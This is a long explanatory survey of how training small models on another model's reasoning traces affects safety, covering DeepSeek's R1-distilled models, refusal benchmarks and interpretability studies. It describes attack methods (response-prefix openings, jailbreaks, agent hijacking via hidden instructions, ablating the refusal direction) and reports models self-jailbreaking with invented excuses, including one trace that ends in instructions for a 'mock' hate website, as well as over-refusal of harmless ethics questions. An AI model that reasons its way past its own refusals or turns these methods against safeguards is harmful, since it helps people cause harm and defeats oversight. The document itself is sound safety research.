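# Reasoning traces as training data: what happens to safety when one AI model learns from another's reasoning

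## Reasoning traces and how one model learns from another's

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it gives an answer. This writing is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model usually puts the trace between two markers and the answer after the second. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that the model generates both parts in the same way, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Traces vary widely in length. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, uses fewer than 100 tokens on 1 + 1 and more than 18,000 on the hardest competition problems.

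Developers want these traces because other models can learn from them. In trace distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to reproduce traces written by another (the teacher). The student is often much smaller than the teacher, and the training usually makes it far better at mathematics and programming. The effect on its safety is harder to predict. Solved maths problems don't appear to teach a model anything about whether to help someone build a bomb, but training on them alters the same network that handles such requests.

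Here is an invented training example, with the three parts that a real one has:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Problem | How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5? |
| Trace | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so 53. Wait, 15 is in both lists, so I have counted some numbers twice. The multiples of 15 are 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. That's six. 53 − 6 = 47. Quick check up to 15: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 makes seven, and 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. Good. |
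| Answer | 47 |

DeepSeek argues that human solutions are poor training material for reasoning because they often omit reflection and verification. A textbook, for example, would print the finished solution without the mistakes, corrections and checks. DeepSeek instead developed these habits in its models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training shifts it towards the ones that score well. R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, was scored only on whether its final answers were correct and whether it kept to the format. During training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in its output.

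Copying that discovery costs much less than making it did. DeepSeek estimates that it used 101,000 GPU hours ($202,000 at rental prices) to train R1-Zero and 5,000 hours ($10,000) to make its dataset of worked examples.

### How trace distillation works

The developer first chooses prompts, which are mostly mathematics and code problems because their answers can be checked. As a result, the dataset does not normally include requests for help with a crime.

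Next the teacher attempts each problem several times. Because a language model samples its tokens at random, the attempts differ, and some go wrong.

The developer then filters the traces. DeepSeek kept only the correct attempts. It checked some problems with a simple rule, and for others it had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the attempt with a reference answer. It also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because people found them hard to read. A rule for the example above would check only that the answer is 47, so a trace that reached 47 through two errors that cancel would pass.

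What remains is the fine-tuning. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) sets out the standard arrangement: the dataset is a list of pairs, each with an input $x$ and an output $y$, where $y$ is a trace followed by an answer. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student to make this quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\left(y^{i}_{t}\mid x^{i},\, y^{i}_{<t}\right)$$

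Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, the numbers that training changes. The number of examples is $N$, $x^i$ is the $i$-th problem, and $T_i$ is the length in tokens of the teacher's trace and answer. The token $y^i_t$ is the $t$-th of these, and $y^i_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The student assigns probability $p_\theta$ to the teacher's next token after reading the problem and the teacher's text so far. If that probability is 0.9, the token adds about 0.1 to the loss; if it is 0.01, the token adds about 4.6. So the student gets a low loss by predicting each token the teacher wrote.

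Two properties of this formula matter for safety. It has no term for whether a statement is true or a request is harmful, and it weights every token equally, so most of the training signal comes from the trace and very little from the final "47". If the dataset contains no harmful requests, the loss is the same whether or not the student would refuse them, so any change in its refusals is a side effect of changing $\theta$ for another purpose.

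All of this is off-policy training, in which the student learns from text another model wrote. In on-policy training, the student writes its own attempts and a teacher or grader scores them. An off-policy student practises only continuing the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. On-policy training removes that mismatch, and since it uses text the student already tends to produce, one might expect it to disturb unrelated behaviour less. Developers also combine the two. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which learned to reason from a much larger Qwen3 model through both kinds of distillation, without the reinforcement learning that the larger model went through.

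### The R1-distilled models

DeepSeek released six student models alongside R1. Their training set had 804,745 samples averaging about 5,400 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Mathematics accounted for 395,285 samples and code for 211,129, with about 10,000 each for science and logic. The other 177,812 were general samples covering writing, factual questions, translation, and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek reused material from V3's training for much of this last group.

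The student models began as open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, and each was trained on the data two or three times. The scores below are for the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition.

| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 |
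| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 |

R1 itself scored 79.8, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason in this way, scored 9.3. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of R1's traces. That version scored 47.0, far below the 72.6 achieved by imitating R1.

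DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning to the students, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety training for them. R1 itself received some safety training in its last stage of reinforcement learning. Part of the score in that stage came from a safety reward model, a separate network that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

The reasoning samples came from an intermediate version of R1, according to DeepSeek's appendix, although DeepSeek describes the dataset as samples from R1. That version had finished the first stage of reinforcement learning but had not yet reached the stage with the safety reward. Later tests suggest that the students refuse little, but this would be only weak evidence that safeguards cannot pass through traces, because the teacher may have had few to pass on. The general samples could have included some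 refusals from V3, but DeepSeek names no safety category among them.

Only one of the six starting models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, had already been tuned to follow instructions and refuse some of them. The other five were base models, raw text predictors without that tuning, so it makes little sense to ask whether distillation removed their refusals.

### Where traces come from, and who allows it

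Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight reasoning model, run it on their own problems and keep every trace it prints. DeepSeek published one such model, R1, under the permissive MIT licence.

Other developers do not need to run a teacher themselves, because they can use traces that someone else has collected. Within months of R1's release, several groups had compiled datasets of maths and coding problems, each problem with one or more checked R1 traces. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys these datasets and the models trained on them. A student may therefore learn from R1's traces through people who had no dealings with DeepSeek.

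Users can reach closed models only through an API, the interface through which customers send requests, and providers differ in how much of the reasoning trace they return. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents a field that returns the trace alongside the answer. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries of the raw trace that users can turn on. OpenAI withholds the raw trace and provides a summary on request. Anthropic's newer models return an empty field by default. Users can request a summary, but according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the trace itself. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

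The usual terms for distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate distillation come from the Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or when an open model's licence permits it. It describes adversarial distillation as often involving covert or indirect access, where malicious actors who can see only a model's outputs train a student on them, frequently in breach of the developer's terms of use. A teacher's owner can also train the student on the teacher's internal activations or on the probabilities it gives to each possible token, which outsiders do not normally see.

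According to the brief, reasoning traces are a prime target. An outsider may ask the model to show its reasoning on hard science questions, improve a rough chain of reasoning, or grade other answers and explain its criteria in detail.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that adversarial distillation can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures. It gives no measurements, and the companies behind it have an obvious commercial interest in the matter, but the mechanism is plausible. The mechanism also doesn't depend on whether the distillation was authorised. DeepSeek made the R1-distilled models from its own model, and they still have no documented safety training. Whether the original developer consented is therefore a poor guide to how safe the student model will be.

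### What a student can inherit

"Capabilities" and "safety measures" need more precise definitions. An ability is something a model can do, such as planning a chemical synthesis. A safeguard is a refusal, such as declining to plan the synthesis of a nerve agent. A disposition is something the model tends to do without being asked, such as flattering its user or cheating on a coding task when solving it honestly is hard. Testers can measure abilities with exams and safeguards with lists of harmful requests. Dispositions are harder to measure because the tester has to build a situation in which the behaviour could appear and then see whether it does.

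DeepSeek concedes that R1's better reasoning makes its plans more workable when someone tricks it into answering a dangerous question. A student model that becomes more capable without stronger safeguards is therefore a bigger risk than before, even if it answers the same share of harmful requests.

In a reasoning model, the safeguard operates partly through the trace, which is a reason to think that training on traces could change it. Yamaguchi and colleagues had four open models write five traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each trace. They scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full and specific help). The scores varied much less when the trace was held fixed, so the model must make part of the decision while writing the trace.

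They then examined prompts where the choice of trace clearly determined the outcome. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of the trace was often enough to determine it. On a request about identity theft, when the trace opened with the model "trying to figure out" how someone might commit it, the score averaged 0.98 over 15 attempts. When the trace opened by noting that "someone is asking me" how to commit it, the average was 0.00. The same two sentences gave averages of 1.00 and 0.13 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a different model with the same teacher. The researchers suggest that both students may have inherited the association from R1.

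The maths data may explain part of this. The sample maths trace that DeepSeek printed begins with a statement about trying to solve the problem, so a student trained on hundreds of thousands of similar traces might start the same way when the problem is a crime. But the maths data can't explain all of it, because another "trying to figure out" opening scored only 0.18 in the Llama student, and the experiment's prompts were deliberately chosen so that the model could go either way.

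When a student model trains on a teacher's reasoning traces, safety behaviour can transfer, degrade or invert. It transfers if the student picks up the teacher's safety behaviour, and degrades if the student ends up less safe than it was before training. It inverts if the student changes in the opposite direction from what the data appear to teach, as when traces full of careful refusals leave the student more willing to help with harm.

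These outcomes are measured by different comparisons and can occur together. Suppose a teacher answers 20% of harmful requests, and a student that used to answer 5% also answers 20% after training on the teacher's traces. The teacher's behaviour has transferred, and the student's safety has degraded. An experiment that measures only the student's final rate cannot show either outcome.

### Attack success rate

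Those percentages are attack success rates. A tester sends a model a fixed list of harmful requests, sometimes wrapped in a jailbreak (wording designed to get around refusals), and measures the share it answers. If the model answers 30 requests out of 200, the rate is 15%. A higher rate means the model is less safe. Few teams can read thousands of responses by hand, so another language model usually grades them, and the measured rate depends a lot on how it does so.

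DeepSeek ran into several of the difficulties when it tested R1 on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The benchmark's usual grader, a fairly small model, was unreliable, so DeepSeek replaced it with GPT-4o. R1 still did badly, partly because of copyright. When it agreed to produce the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", the test counted that as unsafe. A student's attack success rate can likewise combine answers about song lyrics with answers about explosives unless the tester reports the categories separately.

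Whether the grader reads the trace affects the score even more. On DeepSeek's scale, where 100 is perfectly safe, R1 scored 35 on HarmBench when the grader read the trace and 58 when it read only the answer. Presumably some traces contained harmful material that the answers left out. With the company's external filter on, the two scores rose to 89 and 96. The downloadable weights don't include the filter, so the lower pair of scores is the relevant one for open students.

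StrongREJECT, the grader that Yamaguchi and colleagues used, uses only the request and the final answer. It gives lower scores to vague or unconvincing answers, whereas a yes-or-no grader would count any attempt to help as a success. This difference matters especially for distillation, because training on traces can make a student's answers more competent. On a graded scale, that looks like a loss of safety even if the student refuses as often as before.

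Attack success rates also vary by chance. On some prompts the same model refused about half the time, depending on which trace it happened to write, so the result of a test that samples each request once can shift by several points between runs. A model that refuses everything also gets a perfect attack success rate of zero. Benchmarks such as XSTest detect this over-refusal by including harmless questions that sound dangerous, and a student's score on those questions should be reported with its attack success rate.

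## Safety tests of released models trained on reasoning traces

The quickest way to test the safety of distilled models is to download some, send them harmful requests and count how many they answer. Most researchers who do this choose the R1-distilled models because DeepSeek published the weights and an outline of the training. The drawback is that DeepSeek chose the starting models, the teacher and the data, and it did not release pairs of models that differ in only one of these.

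### Attack success rates

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, compared five of the R1-distilled models with Instruct models of the same family and size, which Alibaba and Meta had tuned to refuse harmful requests. The 1,033 test prompts came from four benchmarks, including StrongREJECT, which consists of plain harmful requests, and WildJailbreak, in which the requests are wrapped in jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, was used to classify each response as safe or unsafe. The paper reports the percentage of safe responses, which the table subtracts from 100 to give an attack success rate.

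| Family and size | StrongREJECT: Instruct | StrongREJECT: distilled | WildJailbreak: Instruct | WildJailbreak: distilled | Average of four: Instruct | Average of four: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 7.7 | 81.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 18.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 4.5 | 63.9 | 42.8 | 50.0 | 19.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama 8B | 1.0 | 40.9 | 26.8 | 46.8 | 15.0 | 44.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 1.0 | 31.6 | 34.0 | 40.0 | 13.5 | 35.5 |
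| Qwen 32B | 0.6 | 25.9 | 30.4 | 41.6 | 12.0 | 31.6 |

At every size, the distilled model answered more harmful requests than the Instruct model. The gap was widest on plain requests, which the Instruct models almost always refused. It was much narrower on WildJailbreak because the Instruct models quite often answered those harmful requests too.

However, DeepSeek trained all five students from base models, not from these Instruct models, so the table can't show that the traces removed any refusals. It is mainly useful for choosing whether to download a student or the Instruct model it is compared with.

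In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) at Huawei tried to compare students with their actual starting models. They tested 32 open models, including five distilled from R1 or its May 2025 update, R1-0528, on about 22,000 prompts from AdvBench, XSTest, HarmBench, SorryBench and StrongREJECT. They ran a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, nine times on each response and took the majority verdict. They counted a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer was unsafe.

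They also attacked the models with text that imitates the start of a compliant trace, such as "Okay, I need to come up with strategies to", followed by the harmful task. A prompt-suffix attack puts this text at the end of the user's request. A response-prefix attack puts it at the start of the model's reply, so the model continues from it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use a response-prefix attack, and a few commercial APIs also allow it. On average across all 32 models, the suffix attack raised the attack success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the prefix attack raised it by 35 to 41.

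The R1-distilled models were among the three most vulnerable of the thirteen families, along with Seed-OSS from ByteDance and an old Mistral model. Li and colleagues conclude that distilling reasoning in this simple way causes "a systematic degradation of safety alignment". Their individual comparisons are more mixed:

| Student | Comparison model | Benchmark and attack | Comparison model, % | Student, % |
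|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | AdvBench, prompt suffix | 7.9 | 58.6 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | SorryBench, stronger prompt suffix | 16.1 | 9.0 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | SorryBench, stronger response prefix | 36.5 | 37.3 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student also resisted the suffix attack better than its base model did, so two of the five students improved on that attack. The word "systematic" better describes the team's overall ranking, which takes the most successful attack on each benchmark and averages the five results. By that worst-case measure, the distilled models consistently did worse than their base models. Li and colleagues suggest that learning to reason made the students better at following whatever they read, including a planted opening.

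The Llama result is the most informative of these, because that student is the only one of DeepSeek's original six that started from a model already trained to refuse harmful requests. The result covers only one model on one benchmark under one attack, and the comparison isn't exact, since DeepSeek started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Li and colleagues tested the earlier 3.1 version. But Meta had trained both versions to refuse, and a 51-point difference seems too large for the version change to explain.

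The rule for grading traces also makes reasoning models look less safe. On SorryBench, with no attack, four models that can switch their reasoning on and off gave unsafe answers to 9.3% of requests with it off. With it on, they gave unsafe answers to 10.8%, or 16.3% when unsafe traces counted too. A student that writes traces can therefore look several percentage points less safe than a starting model that writes none, even if their answers are equally safe. Li and colleagues add that Qwen3Guard sometimes flags a trace that only discusses a harmful request before refusing it.

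The two studies also differ on model size, with Wang and colleagues finding larger distilled models safer and Li and colleagues finding them more vulnerable. This is probably because Li's team scored each model by its worst result under attack, and a more capable model may be better at continuing a planted plan.

### Distillation compared with other training

These results don't show whether the problem comes from copying a teacher or from reasoning training of any kind. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models trained in three ways. They tested four R1-distilled models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. For fine-tuning, they tested three sizes of s1.1, a small open reasoning model. For reinforcement learning, they tested DeepScaleR, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two Qwen3 models with 4 billion each. They used Instruct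 models as the baseline and graded only the final answers.

The Instruct models responded safely to 80% of the harmful requests in HADES, while the distilled models did so for only 20%. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' results. The other tests measure dispositions that a refusal benchmark misses. In the toxicity test, a model continues an offensive passage and an automatic scorer rates the continuation. In the stereotype test, the model says whether it agrees with a statement such as "Rich people are smelly". In the ethics test, it judges whether someone in a short everyday story did wrong. In the news test, it is asked about events after its training data ended, and the right response is to decline.

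| Measure, % | Instruct | Distilled | Fine-tuned (s1.1) | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.72 | 20.28 | 41.93 | 31.37 |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.91 | 10.50 | 4.46 | 14.40 |
| Ethics questions: correct | 59.14 | 52.49 | 25.72 | 53.31 |
| Ethics questions: refused | 0.52 | 32.00 | 82.73 | 15.77 |
| News after the cutoff: refused | 24.52 | 8.15 | 77.39 | 16.66 |

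The distilled models also leaked private information less often than the Instruct models. Kini and colleagues gave each model the personal details of five people and then asked for one of those details. When the prompt included three examples of an assistant disclosing such details, the Instruct models leaked them 96.53% of the time and the distilled models 49.70%. When the examples showed an assistant declining, the rates were 22.36% for the Instruct models and 5.12% for the distilled models. With no examples, the difference was small, at 86.30% for the Instruct models and 81.47% for the distilled models.

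Overall, the distilled models look close to the baseline on toxicity, worse on stereotypes and better on privacy, but they refuse too many harmless ethics questions. Most of the averages cover only three or four models, and in the toxicity average, large changes cancel out. Toxicity rose by 11 points in both the 1.5B Qwen student and the Llama student relative to their Instruct counterparts, but fell by 17 points in the 7B Qwen student and 5 points in the 14B one. The Instruct average also includes a Qwen3 model that has no distilled counterpart. Without it, the toxicity baseline is 20.01, close to the distilled models' 20.28.

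The rise in stereotyping comes almost entirely from the smallest student, which gave stereotyped responses 39% of the time, against 16% for its counterpart. The other three students averaged 1.0%, against 0.7% for their counterparts. When the prompt told the models to hate a particular group, the Llama student gave stereotyped responses far less often than its counterpart (22% against 79%). The rise may be explained at least as well by a very small model losing some of its ability to follow instructions, so I would not conclude that R1's traces teach stereotypes.

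The groups also overlap. The s1.1 models were trained on about 1,000 reasoning traces from R1, so they are also trace-distilled models, although they aren't labeled that way. DeepScaleR is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning added. Its toxicity score of 23.59 is nearly the same as the original model's 23.29, so at least some of the toxicity attributed to reinforcement learning in the table was probably present before that training.

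The s1.1 models were trained from the same Instruct models that serve as their baseline, so the comparison is fairer than it is for DeepSeek's students. Toxicity rose in all three s1.1 models. Their refusals are harder to interpret. The smallest model refused all the short ethics questions, but refused none of them after seeing five worked examples. It seems to have failed to reply in the required form until the examples fixed the problem. This doesn't explain the refusals of the R1-distilled models, which increased with examples.

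Kini and colleagues attribute the regressions to drift, meaning that training moves the model's whole pattern of responses away from the baseline. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reasoning model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the baseline gives it. The researchers sample responses from the reasoning model and average the log of the ratio $P(y\mid x)/Q(y\mid x)$. The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the reasoning model gives responses the baseline would be unlikely to give. On the news questions, the divergence was 294 for the smallest s1.1 model and 12 for the smallest R1-distilled model. On the toxicity prompts, it was 474 and 357.

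The model with the largest divergence tended to do worst. But the measure adds up differences over every token, so it rises with longer responses, such as the roughly 150 words the toxicity task asks for. It also compares DeepSeek's student with an Instruct model that the student wasn't trained from, so some of the "drift" existed before the training on R1's traces. Kini and colleagues describe the analysis as diagnostic, not causal.

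### Where distilled models decide to refuse

An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse by the first words of its answer, but a reasoning model could decide at any point in its trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues, who showed how much a student's opening sentence can matter, also tracked the decision through the rest of the trace. They split a trace into sentences, kept the first few, and had the model write the remainder ten times. They then kept one more sentence and did the same again. If all ten versions ended the same way, the model had effectively decided by the end of the sentences they had kept.

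In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the ten outcomes usually converged within the first few sentences. They converged gradually over the whole trace in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught to reason about safety rules. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a student that imitates traces may learn the form of deliberation without its full function, writing several paragraphs that appear to weigh the options after the outcome is settled.

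This would help explain why the response-prefix attack works so well on distilled models. The text that Li and colleagues planted ("Okay, I need to come up with strategies to") closely resembles the openings that led the Llama student to comply. If the first sentence determines whether a model complies, an attacker can make it comply by writing that sentence. This failure differs from self-jailbreaking, in which a model identifies a request as harmful but then produces reasoning that justifies answering it.

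The contrast rests on two models that differ in size and safety training as well as in how they learned to reason. It also rests on 32 prompts per model, which the model might either refuse or comply with. Distillation doesn't always produce a model that rarely refuses. Qwen3-8B, which learned from a larger Qwen3 model, refused considerably more often than the two R1-distilled models in the same study.

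Yamaguchi and colleagues also looked for a component of each model's internal activations associated with refusal. They averaged the activations on requests the model refused and on requests it answered, took the difference, and removed that component while the model ran. All four models then answered more harmful requests, although their scores on ordinary reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%. A good refusal rate for an open-weight model therefore describes only the model as released, since users can modify it.

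### Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

The R1-distilled models date from January 2025 and are now far behind the best open models, but government testers have examined newer and larger models. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of R1, R1-0528 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in material such as an email divert a model from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those running on the leading American models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

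These results matter for distillation because R1-0528 wrote the traces used to train the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student that Li and colleagues tested. If that student answers a harmful request, it may simply be doing what its teacher would have done.

Results for later models are less uniform. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Beijing company Z.ai that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaks often made its responses less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing working exploits for known software flaws without any malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the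 American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reached a similar conclusion. Kimi K3 is even more capable at hacking, and in these tests its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

CAISI's comparisons with American models are imperfect. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, but tested the American models with their developers' external filters switched on. That is fair to a customer choosing between products, but it is weaker evidence of what each model learned in training. A presidential plan also directs the agency to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI's 2025 announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary celebrating American dominance. Still, the measured gap on jailbreaks is too wide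 to dismiss on these grounds.

A bigger obstacle to studying inheritance is that outsiders don't know what these models learned from. NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, a description of an earlier Kimi reasoning model, lists both the collection and the labelling of the model's training data as "Undisclosed". A refusal test can't show whether allegations about the source of such data are true, or separate the effect of another model's traces from that of the developer's own safety training.

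### Choosing the right baseline

In each of the invented cases below, the student answers 30% of harmful requests after training on a teacher's traces.

| Case | Starting model, % | Teacher, % | Student, % | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 30 | 30 | The student became less safe and now matches its teacher |
| B | 60 | 30 | 30 | The student became safer and now matches its teacher |
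| C | 30 | 5 | 30 | Nothing changed, and the teacher's safeguards did not pass on |
| D | 5 | 5 | 30 | The student became less safe although its teacher was safe |

A tester who looks only at the teacher can't tell A from B, or C from D. Looking only at the starting model doesn't separate A from D, which matters because a safer teacher might solve the problem in case A but wouldn't in case D, where the training itself caused the damage.

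All three models also need to be evaluated on the same test. The published figures for R1-0528 and its Qwen3 student come from different sets of requests, attacks and graders, so comparing 94% with 9% or 37% would be meaningless.

Choosing a baseline for a distilled model can be difficult. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Kini and colleagues compared it with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the two models differ in their mathematical training and instruction tuning as well as in whether they were trained on R1's traces. Any of these could explain a difference in toxicity. Using the mathematics model as the baseline would also be a problem, because a base model may fail to answer a harmful request only because it does not follow requests reliably. Teaching it to give coherent answers could raise its attack success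 rate without weakening any safeguard.

A high rate may also overstate the danger. The smallest R1-distilled model had the worst safety results in the study by Wang and colleagues, but it scored only 30.8% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test where guessing would score about 25%. Its instructions for making a weapon would probably be wrong. The 32-billion-parameter student answered half as many harmful requests but scored 56.6% on the same test, so the help it did give would be more useful to a criminal. Even CAISI's biology test measures only how much relevant detail a response contains, not whether the detail is accurate.

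Even all three scores would leave some doubt about the cause. In case A, the student might have copied its teacher's willingness to help, or it might have lost its refusals through fine-tuning and reached 30% by coincidence. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to train several copies of one starting model on the same problems, changing only who wrote the solutions or what the traces contain.

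## Experiments with traces that contain nothing harmful

Several research teams have trained models on reasoning traces that cover only mathematics, science or code. This training often still weakens a model's refusals, and the teams disagree about whether it erases them or teaches the model to reason its way around them.

### Self-jailbreaking

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The reasoning models answered 60% to 95% of the requests, while the models they were trained from answered fewer than 5%.

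The s1.1 models again give the fairest comparison, because they started from Qwen2.5 Instruct models that already refused harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 80.2% of such requests.

GPT-5 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and Yong and Bach counted everything above 1 as harmful, including a mostly unhelpful answer with a single useful detail. They also fixed each trace at 500 tokens, which may have cut some off before the model could refuse. These choices make the rates look worse than those in stricter studies, but the starting models almost never scored above 1 under the same grading.

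Many of the traces contained a statement that the request was harmful, followed by an excuse for answering it anyway. This is self-jailbreaking, and the excuses resemble the ones people use to trick chatbots. Some are assumptions that the user means well, that the scenario is hypothetical or fictional, or that the purpose is educational. Others are speculation about legal exceptions or about some good the answer could do. Depending on the model, roughly 20% to 60% of the successful attacks involved at least one sentence with such an excuse. GPT-5 labelled the traces, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own labels for 250 traces.

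When asked to help create a white supremacist website, for example, s1.1-7B begins its trace by working out how to do it, starting with the domain name and hosting. In the sixth sentence it notes that promoting hate is illegal in many places, and in the seventh it suggests a mock website for educational purposes. Later, between reminders to be careful, it suggests that the user might be curious, writing a story, or researching extremism. The request mentioned none of these purposes. The final answer calls such a website illegal and unethical, then gives instructions for a "mock" one.

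In this trace, the model starts planning before it gives its first excuse. The trace's opening also resembles the "trying to figure out" sentence that Yamaguchi and colleagues linked to compliance in two R1-distilled models. So at least some excuses may justify a course the model has already taken.

The student doesn't seem to have copied the excuses. Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 training data for common ones, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none. The excuses may come from training on traces about hard maths problems, where it often helps to consider what else the question could mean. A model that does the same with a request for stolen credit card numbers might decide that the user is a security tester.

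### Measuring compliance and perceived harm

Yong and Bach measured the model's activations to see what these sentences do inside it. Activations are the numbers that each layer produces as it processes a token. A layer of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model produces 3,584 of them, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If helpful responses tend to produce points in one region and refusals in another, the arrow from the average refusal to the average helpful response is a direction for compliance.

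Yong and Bach took their directions from the Instruct model that s1.1-7B started from. They gave it 100 XSTest questions that touch on safety, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Some instructions told the model always to help, and others told it always to decline. The researchers kept the responses that followed the instructions, averaged the activations in each group and took the difference. For perceived harmfulness, they asked the model to classify the questions as safe or unsafe, with instructions that dictated the verdict. The score at layer $l$ is

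$$s_l=\frac{h_l\cdot v_l}{\lVert V\rVert}$$

where $h_l$ is the activation, $v_l$ is the direction at that layer, and $V$ joins the directions from all the layers into one long vector. Dividing by the length of $V$ puts the layers on a common scale. A higher score means that the activation points further in the chosen direction.

At the end of a harmful prompt, before the model wrote a trace, the compliance score was strongly negative in the starting model and strongly positive in s1.1-7B. Training on the maths and science traces had therefore shifted the model towards compliance before it wrote any excuses.

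The researchers then measured how much each sentence of a trace changed the model's scores. Across 102 hand-labelled cases, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. They also went back to just before that sentence in each trace and had the model rewrite it until GPT-5 no longer classed it as self-jailbreaking. The replacements changed compliance by −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by 0.1. Since the text before the sentence was identical in both versions, the self-jailbreaking must have caused the shift.

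Finally, they steered the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations as it wrote. Without steering, about 90% of the answers contained at least an outline of how to carry out the request. Adding the perceived-harmfulness direction right after the excuse made the model refuse more often, and stronger steering produced more refusals. Subtracting the compliance direction had a similar effect.

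The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a strong enough signal of harm might make a model refuse regardless of why it had complied. The harmfulness scores also depend on which tokens Yong and Bach used to compute the direction. For both models, harmful prompts scored as safe with response tokens and as unsafe with prompt tokens. The scores dropped at self-jailbreaking sentences with both methods, so the changes are more trustworthy than the absolute levels.

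A simpler test supports the idea that the excuses have an effect. Yong and Bach added self-jailbreaking sentences from s1.1-7B to the original requests, and the added sentences got past the refusals of s1.1-7B's starting model and of models from other families. But a model can make an excuse and still respond safely. When they retrained s1.1-7B with 50 safety examples mixed in, about 37% of its safe responses followed a trace with a self-jailbreaking sentence.

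### Long traces and short solutions

Any fine-tuning can change which requests a model refuses, even without reasoning traces. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) finds that harmless training examples that shift a model from refusing to complying can also make it comply with harmful requests. An experiment on traces therefore needs a comparison with fine-tuning without them.

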